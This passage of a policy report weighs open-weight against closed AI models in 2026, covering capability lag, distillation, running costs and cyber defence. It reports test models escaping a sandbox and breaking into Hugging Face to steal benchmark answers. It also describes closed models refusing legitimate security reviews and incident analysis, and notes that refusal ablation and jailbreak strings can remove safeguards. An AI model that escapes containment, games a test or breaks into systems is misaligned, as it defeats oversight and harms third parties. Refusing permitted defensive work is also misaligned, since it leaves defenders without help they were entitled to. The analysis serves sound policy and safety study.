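Scores are uncertain, so researchers also have to decide what counts as a match. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its test results, and counted two models as matched if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher.

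Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger. Developers of closed models don't always release their strongest ones, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

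CAISI saw the same pattern when it tested GLM-5.2 on software engineering. The model scored 75% on a public benchmark, against 81% for GPT-5.5, but only 42% against 78% on a private benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. If a test is too easy, its scores may not show a gap at all. GLM-5.2 and the closed models all scored above 95% on two of CAISI's three mathematics tests, which left almost no room for a difference.

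Researchers also choose how many tokens of text a model may process before they stop it. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that rated models by how long their hacking tasks would take a human expert. GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model from OpenAI, succeeded at half of the tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers gave it ten million tokens for the tasks it had failed, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. The task length for the best models in the study was doubling every 5.7 months, so the increase from the bigger budget equalled about ten months of progress, more than the 5.7 months by which the open-weight GLM-5 trailed the closed models.

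### Measurements from 2026

The most detailed figures on hacking come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models. The institute had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

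The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest need only a technical background, and the hardest would normally need someone with ten years' experience in security. Models had five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens and using all 96 of the institute's tasks did not change which closed models were the closest match.

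The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one called The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over a full run of 100 million tokens, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. If UK AISI had stopped every run at step 11, GLM-5.2 would have seemed only four months behind.

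UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. Clark interprets the longer lag as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest. He co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in that conclusion, but results on private tests also support it.

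CAISI's general estimate combines results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks, using a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of success. This lets CAISI compare models tested on different benchmarks, but it reduces every skill to a single number, so GLM-5.2's excellent mathematics can make up for weak programming.

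By this method, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 much closer to the best closed models. The table shows how much the estimates for GLM-5.2 varied.

| Who measured GLM-5.2, and on what | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months or less |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
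| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The shortest lag comes from the company that sells the model, and the two government institutes agree closely on hacking.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced a month after GLM-5.2, was better at hacking than that model but still far behind the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 tasks K3 never built an exploit that took full control of its target, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed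 models completed it six and seven times.

The institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards for these tests, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what customers could get from them. The institutes also did not convert K3's results into a lag in months. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but could not verify any success by K3 on its hardest set of tasks.

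It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's figures for the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but in October Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a broad index of hacking tests. For general ability, Epoch AI's average lag rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The most recent measurement, published on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind.

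*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. It divides the history of language models into three eras, defined by larger models, then step-by-step reasoning, then work as agents. At the start of each era, a closed developer jumps ahead, and other developers work out what it did and close the gap. The measured lag is therefore longer just after a jump than late in the era.

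Cloutier and colleagues also found that in each era, open-weight models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the era before. With three eras, this finding rests on only two comparisons. By the time an open-weight model matches an era's first closed model, better closed models are usually on sale.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected defenders. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, the two models built complete exploits about equally often, so the lag for this skill was a little under five months.

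The gap had looked much longer a month earlier. In July, UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would make the same leap as Mythos Preview, and later that month Kimi K3 built no complete exploits on the same benchmark. One release then closed most of the gap. A government that had relied on the July result might have expected more time than it had.

The example is weaker evidence about lag in general. It compares the two models on a single skill, and GLM-5.3 was further behind on Barry's broader index. Closed models had also improved by then. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Also, people cite this case because an open-weight model did catch up. A list of such cases leaves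 out abilities that no open-weight model has matched yet, so it will make the typical lag look too short.

### Why open-weight models catch up

Developers can often work out how a rival's model does something new after seeing it work. Some also publish their methods, as Z.ai did in a technical report covering its models from GLM-130B to GLM-4. Later developers can then reach the same level with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, took about an eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's general index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, since OpenAI hasn't published the figure, but Kimi K2.5 would still have taken much less computation unless that estimate is far too high.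 Toner bases her case against relying on nonproliferation on this decline in the computing power needed to match earlier models.

Developers can now also catch up through post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it by having it practise on more varied tasks, with more computing power, and rewarding success. Lambert reports that American data companies have been selling training material to Chinese developers, who may therefore be buying many of the same practice tasks as their American rivals. He says nobody yet knows how large this trade is.

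Lambert thinks the most important cause is how quickly companies release what they have. He estimates that Z.ai publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, partly for testing. If so, measurements based on release dates miss part of the closed developers' lead. Release dates are still the right ones to use for someone worried about criminals, because criminals can't use an unreleased model. Someone who shares Amodei's fear of a secret military model would want to know how far ahead the unreleased models are.

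### How much distillation contributes

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had used Fable's best answers to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the joint British and American test is consistent with his allegation. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that copied Fable's answers would collect plenty of general knowledge and programming but few exploits.

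Another possible explanation for that pattern is that Moonshot didn't train K3 much on building exploits. GLM-5.3 makes this more plausible, because it came close to Mythos Preview at the task that Anthropic's filters make hardest to copy, even though the public had never had access to Mythos Preview. Z.ai could still have used distillation to teach its models ordinary programming, which the hacking skill depends on.

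Lambert doubts that distillation is the main cause. He argues that a developer can copy a model's answers but not the practice tasks, the software that runs them at scale or the skill of combining them in training. But he also cites recent research showing simple ways to extract a closed model's reasoning, which Chinese companies could exploit on a large scale. He is surprised that American companies have asked the government for help before fixing this weakness themselves.

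People also disagree about how good a distilled model can be. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and seem comparable only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example.

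None of this evidence shows what share of the catching up is due to distillation. A better test would be to track rivals' progress after a closed developer hides its model's reasoning and blocks accounts it suspects of distillation. If rivals then improved more slowly at the skills they could no longer copy, but at their usual pace in others, distillation had probably been speeding up their progress in those skills. Without such a test, a government can't know how much time it would gain by stopping distillation.

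### Chips

According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Those shares are based on where the chips are rather than who uses them, and Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in other countries. Kratsios accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300, which is subject to US export controls.

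A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict this remote use. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all such access.

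Moonshot's expectation is the best available clue to how much chips matter, but it is second-hand and describes a complete loss of access to them. The rule is also too new to have affected any lag that researchers have measured. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that export controls can slow the development of future models but can't recall weights that are already public.

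### The cost of running a large model

A released model is of little use to an attacker who can't afford to run it. CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 compressed to store each weight in half the usual space, and confirmed that this version could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two tests. Even compressed, the weights take up about 750 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 2.8 terabytes at the same level of compression, far more than a single machine with eight of the usual specialised processors can hold.

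Paying someone else to run the model is cheap. UK AISI calculated what its tests would cost at the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | One long simulated attack (100 million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could try 71 times with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts help only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, and it got less far than the other two models. But on short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Harder work costs more. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, for example, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) spent about $1,000 on computing for each Firefox attack they had GLM-5.3 build, which most criminal groups could still afford.

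Hosting companies can watch for misuse, so attackers who want secrecy need a model that fits on hardware they control, and they may not have to wait long for one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. That is shorter than the couple of years in Toner's illustration. The finding may not hold for models that can carry out long attacks, which came later and must process far more text to do so. But a month after Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 outscored it on many tests at about a quarter of the size.

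### Whether holding back is pointless

Many supporters of release argue that if one developer withholds a model, another will publish an equivalent. Lambert said that if GLM-5.3 didn't spread advanced hacking abilities, another model would. He is probably right over several years, since the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. But a developer deciding whether to publish needs to know how soon that will happen, and the releases of 2026 allow a rough estimate. The table assumes that all other developers would have kept to the same schedule.

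| Who holds back | Next open-weight model of similar ability | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, with Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro, already out | None |
| Z.ai, with GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3, due by 27 July | About six weeks |
| Z.ai, with GLM-5.3 | None by 16 October, on Barry's hacking index | At least seven weeks |
| Every leading closed developer, from Mythos Preview onwards | GLM-5.3 | Almost five months, for building exploits |

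The argument is therefore strong for a company whose model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. It is much weaker for the developer of the best open-weight model, and weakest for the companies with the strongest closed models, which are months ahead of any open-weight model.

Those companies gain the full five months only if all of them hold back. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. If OpenAI had published the model's weights that day, Anthropic would have gained about two weeks for those abilities by holding back Mythos Preview. It would have gained more time for building exploits, on which CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 41 and Mythos Preview at 57.

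Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law against publishing weights would currently do little to delay the spread of these capabilities. It would prevent the release of models like Ergo, but better ones would still be available. The law would matter if an American company were about to publish a model as strong as the best closed ones, but none of the three leading American companies has done that recently.

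Chinese developers would gain more time by withholding their weights, but perhaps not much more. If Kimi K3.1 Pro and its Chinese rivals had stayed private, the public would still have had Ergo and been about six months behind closed models instead of three. The gain of about three months is an upper limit if Amazon's plans for Ergo stayed the same, because another non-Chinese open model might be better than Ergo. The gain could be larger if Amazon relied on methods or models that Chinese companies had published.

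Chinese companies don't publish the weights of every model. Epoch AI's records show that Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety reasons. Lambert notes that good benchmark scores raise Z.ai's share price, but a company can announce its scores without releasing the model's weights. Chinese developers could therefore become more cautious about releasing weights, for commercial reasons or because their government told them to, so American companies can't be sure that they will keep publishing.

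A delay most benefits those who can use the withheld model in the meantime. Fasano and colleagues describe Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview as a head start for trusted defenders. A hospital without access benefits only if its software suppliers have access and the hospital installs their fixes.

The value of a few months' delay also depends on the threat. A software company can repair many flaws in five months, but Amodei expects defences against engineered viruses to take years. UK AISI warns that its figures for hacking can't be applied to other abilities, so they don't show how long open-weight models will take to match closed ones at helping with biology. If that lag is also about five months, most of the work on vaccines and protective equipment would still be unfinished when open-weight models caught up.

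## Whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers

The July letter's signatories expect open weights to help defenders more than attackers, while Amodei doubts it. In the formula above, they disagree about d, the share of the added attacks that defenders prevent. No published study has measured d for an open-weight model, but events in 2026 showed a lot about what it depends on.

### One flaw against all of them

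Defenders have some advantages. They have the source code of their own software, which attackers often lack, and they can search it for flaws before release. Open weights let them run a model on that code without sending it to another company, and examine the model itself to learn how it fails before using it on their network. Once they fix a flaw and everyone installs the fix, attackers can no longer use it.

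Attackers have an advantage because one flaw may be enough. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. Defenders use a model to fix 95 of them, and an attacker with the same model has a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining five. The attacker then has a 67% chance of finding at least one. If defenders fix 99, that chance falls to 20%. Defenders may therefore gain little from a model until they have fixed nearly all the flaws. The example overstates the attacker's advantage, since an attacker often has to combine several flaws and get past people who are watching for intruders.

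Defenders have more steps to complete than attackers. Someone has to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and publish it, and then every user has to install it. Until they do, the fix can help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems a few weeks earlier.

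### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on ExploitGym, the benchmark for building exploits. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off its customer filters to measure their maximum capabilities. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access and could only fetch software packages through a program called Artifactory. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's answers and broke in to get them.

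SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* dates the intrusion to the weekend of 11 July. The models uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software Hugging Face uses to process data. This let them run their own code on the company's machines, collect login credentials and move through several internal systems. They reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

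Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses language models to separate real warnings from noise, detected an intrusion. The company then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first sent the material to leading closed models through their commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. This local analysis sent none of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

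When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it didn't know whose models had attacked it. OpenAI identified them as its own five days later. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng called the incident a clear example of why open models make defence easier. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the break-in for a different reason when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. They were worried about AI systems escaping human control.

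Hugging Face's business depends on open weights, so it had a reason to describe the incident this way. But OpenAI, which has the opposite incentive, confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face also wrote that the incident "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Vetted access to a closed model might have solved the immediate problem. OpenAI already had a programme that reduces refusals for approved security teams, and it added Hugging Face after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, a closed model might have analysed the log without refusing, and perhaps done it better than GLM-5.2.

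Even with vetted access, the company would have had to send its data to an outside provider. A firm responding to a break-in has good reason not to send its passwords to anyone, and this one could not rule out that the attacker was using the same provider. Fortune (2026) reported only that the model that refused came from a leading American company. Vetted access also has to be arranged before an emergency. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines.

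The incident is therefore good evidence that some defenders need weights they can run themselves, but weaker evidence that developers should publish the strongest models, since GLM-5.2 was good enough to read a log despite being several months behind the best closed models. Developers could also meet the need by giving weights privately to vetted companies, as Özcan and colleagues suggest for high-stakes fields, though each additional copy could be stolen. Saxe considers the same model that helped Hugging Face an emergency because criminals can run it unobserved.

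### Refused security checks

Ng soon had a similar experience. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, he describes asking Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source agent he had just released with a colleague. One stopped early, and the other proposed handing the job to a less capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol mapped out possible attacks on the program before refusing to continue. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 completed the review. Ng's account shows that the closed models obstructed him, but it does not show how much security he gained by switching, because he does not say how many flaws the other two models found.

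He writes that he can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people check their own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could copy it, claim to own it and make an identical request. A provider can tell the owner from the attacker only by finding out who is asking.

Anthropic has tried to do that with its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three levels since October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5 did on 50 test tasks. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. At the lowest level, for defensive work, they still blocked 46. At the second level, for teams authorised to attack their own or clients' systems, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. If the tasks resemble attacks, the lowest level is meant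 to block most of them. Defenders would learn more from how often that level blocks real incident logs like Hugging Face's.

Anthropic also lets business customers use a model's results without using the model directly. Since 21 August, they have been able to have Claude Mythos 5 scan code they own and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting people steer a model themselves. The service would suit Ng's task better than Hugging Face's, because a company investigating a break-in needs to ask questions that nobody planned for. Attackers could also use a list of unrepaired flaws, so the service's safety still depends on checking who owns the code.

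### How many of Glasswing's flaws got repaired

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to equip defenders through gated access. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 (*Project Glasswing*, 2026) with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access to Claude Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in free use.

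Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in a month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. By October Anthropic was claiming at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey that only some partners answered.

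Outsiders can't check most of this. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that the company was asking for trust while withholding details, and that almost nobody had patched anything. Anthropic replies that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. For open-source software, it publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so people can later confirm what it found and when.

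The open-source results are also the best public evidence on repairs. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals on its disclosure dashboard.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers responded | 3,635 |
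| The maintainers released a repair | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about one in eight of the flaws they knew about. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes the repair rate look much lower by comparing 217 repairs with all 37,966 findings. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list. Anthropic's total of 629 also includes repairs that maintainers released without announcing them. Most of the 37,966 findings are unchecked candidates that no maintainer has seen or could be expected to fix.

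VulnCheck's figures over time are more worrying. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the list and marked only 15 more as fixed. Many of the new reports were only weeks old, but the older ones should have been leading to fixes by then.

In May Anthropic gave two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw. That average can only include flaws already patched, and maintainers had then patched just 75 of the 530 serious ones reported to them. The slowest patches were still to come, so the true average must be longer. A patch also protects nobody until people install it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers VulnCheck's analysis for Infosecurity Magazine. The magazine also reported in October that Moody's, the credit-rating company, had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

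Companies that repair their own code patch flaws much faster than open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Some open-source projects asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to a mailing list for open-source security, Stanley (2026) described his projects' processes as "bursting at the seams".

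Part of the burden is sorting real flaws from false ones. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers also received more than 3,200 of the reports without outside review, in many cases because they had asked for every finding. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had assessed 25 of the 34 reports in one batch when VulnCheck published its analysis. He rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity. In an earlier experiment, described in noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), the CyberGym benchmark's creators had to sort through 759 crashes to confirm nine previously unknown flaws.

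Wider access to models would not remove this bottleneck and could make it worse, since more people scanning a popular project may send its maintainers more reports. Access could help if the maintainers ran the model themselves to sort reports and draft repairs. They would still need to check the results, because AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the discoveries matter less than Anthropic suggested. The number would also be low if defenders repaired dangerous flaws before attackers noticed them. A researcher could test between these explanations by checking how often attackers exploited flaws of similar severity that were found by others and repaired as quickly.

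The case for keeping software flaws secret until someone fixes them is getting weaker. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, argues in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that maintainers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. VulnCheck's figures partly support this. The number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in eight weeks, though some of the increase may come from Anthropic's own record-keeping.

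### Z.ai's list and the two-week delay

Z.ai published its own list of flaws with GLM-5.3. On 18 August the list contained 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of high or critical severity. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the other 2,383 secret for the time being. It did not release the weights until 28 August. According to noze, one security company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 56% of the findings, and university laboratories and another security company had submitted many of the rest. The list therefore mostly reflects work by selected partners before the release, which makes it an example of gated access on a smaller scale than Glasswing rather than of open release.

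Nobody has a comparable count of what defenders have done with the public weights. People who download a model don't report back to its developer, so Z.ai can't count either their repairs or their attacks.

The delay gave partners two weeks to prepare before the weights came out, while Glasswing's first partners had nearly five months. Anthropic said it took about two weeks to write a repair for a serious flaw, so the delay left no time for users to install one. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, according to Baptista and Chen. Now that the weights are public, it can enforce this only on the copy it hosts.

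Open release has clearer advantages in price and reach. Glasswing participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once their free credits run out. Z.ai charges $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3, about an eighteenth and a twenty-eighth as much, although a weaker model may need more tokens to find the same flaw. traeai reports that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code. According to noze, GLM-5.2, which is the same size, can run on a machine with about 25 gigabytes of memory if the owner accepts low speed. That speed would be acceptable for a scan that runs all weekend, though frustrating during an attack.

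Glasswing's first partners were mostly large technology companies. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations*, reports that they were in more than 15 countries and worked in sectors including power, water, health care and communications, which had waited two months for access. A small hospital or a town's water company would still have found it hard to meet the security requirements for joining. They benefit when suppliers repair the products they use, but not when the weakness is in software they wrote or set up themselves. Defenders can also lose access, as they did when Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 in June after the government's order.

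Defenders without access to the most advanced models may be at less of a disadvantage than it seems. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without them. A company with hundreds of known flaws and two people to fix them needs help with those fixes more urgently than it needs a better scanner.

### Why biology is different

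Once a software company has written a fix, it can send it to every customer for almost nothing, but a vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to people in clinics. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Western regulators first authorised vaccines that December, which was exceptionally fast. Most of the world waited longer for doses. A model might shorten the design stage, but trial organisers would still have to wait to see whether vaccinated people stayed healthy.

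Defenders against a biological attack also can't start as early as defenders of software. A software company can look for the flaw an attacker would use and fix it in advance, while a vaccine maker usually doesn't know which virus to prepare for. Stockpiles of masks and better ventilation work against many viruses, but they depend more on money and construction than on a language model.

Far fewer defenders also need the most sensitive knowledge in biology than in software security. Almost every organisation has software to protect, so any vetting system will leave out many of them. A government could more plausibly vet the vaccine developers, public health laboratories and makers of synthetic DNA that need a model with dangerous virology in it. The argument that defenders need open weights is therefore weaker in biology, where attackers could also do the most harm.

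### Safety research that used open weights

Researchers who study how to make AI safe are defenders too, and some of their work requires a model's weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) compared the calculations inside 13 open models as they processed harmful and harmless requests. In each model, the researchers found one pattern that largely controlled refusals. Removing it stopped the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. An ordinary API, which returns only answers, would not have allowed these experiments. The finding explained why refusals are so fragile, and people have since used the same method to remove refusals from other models.

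Outside teams also needed weights to find the weaknesses in TAR, the tamper-resistance method. If its inventors had kept the protected models to themselves, developers might have relied on it without knowing about them. Work on open models produced the strings of text that jailbroke several companies' closed models, which revealed a weakness in those closed models.

Other research can be done without the model's weights. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also gave harmful advice and praised AI rule over humans when asked about unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues found a similar effect in an open-weight Qwen model, and later researchers looked for its cause inside the weights of Qwen models, which OpenAI's service would not have allowed.

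Developers could let researchers examine weights in a secure facility, which would be enough for many such experiments, but the developers would decide who gets in. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to assess what its models had done, and said they would publish the terms of their work. OpenAI also encrypted the prototype involved and restricted its own researchers' access to it. This was sensible, but an outside scientist who doubts the official explanation can't repeat the experiment, which anyone could try to do if the weights were published.

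Much of this research doesn't require the newest model. Arditi and colleagues learned how refusals work from models that were already behind the best closed ones. Publishing models a few months late, or publishing smaller versions, would still allow most of this work. Neither would help researchers study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, such as breaking out of a test environment to steal the answers. They would need access to those models, whether or not the developer published them.

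### An experiment that could measure the balance

Researchers could measure d for cyberattacks by varying who has the model. They would recruit organisations and make a working copy of each one's network. Half the organisations, chosen at random, would get the model and six months to repair and install what they could. Professional testers would then attack the copies, some with the model and its refusals removed, others with ordinary hacking tools. The table gives invented results.

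| Share of networks the testers break into | Testers without the model | Testers with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders without the model | 20% | 40% |
| Defenders with the model | 12% | 25% |

If only attackers have the model, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 20% to 40%. If the model is released to everyone, the share rises only to 25%. Defenders' access therefore cancels 15 of the 20 added percentage points, so d is 0.75. If the share after release were 15% instead, d would be 1.25 and the release would make people safer.

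The same results would also help compare gated access with open release. If every defender had the model and attackers didn't, testers would succeed 12% of the time. If a vetting programme reached just a tenth of defenders, the average success rate would be 19% while attackers had nothing comparable, still below the 25% under open release. Once attackers got an equivalent model, the average would jump to 38.5% and stay high until the remaining defenders had time to use one too. A small programme could therefore be safer than open release at first but more dangerous a few months later, which is a reason to expand it quickly.

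The trial would need about 150 networks per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 25%. It would need about 1,100 per group to distinguish 25% from 20%, the comparison that decides whether the release does harm overall. Researchers could use fewer networks if different testers attacked identical copies of each one with and without the model.

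## Disagreements that facts would not settle

Even if researchers ran all the experiments proposed above and everyone accepted the results, people could still disagree about whether to release a model. Two people could put the same numbers into the formula and agree that a release adds a 0.2% chance of a serious attack. One might accept that risk in exchange for a free model that thousands of hospitals can adapt, while the other might not, and more measurements wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

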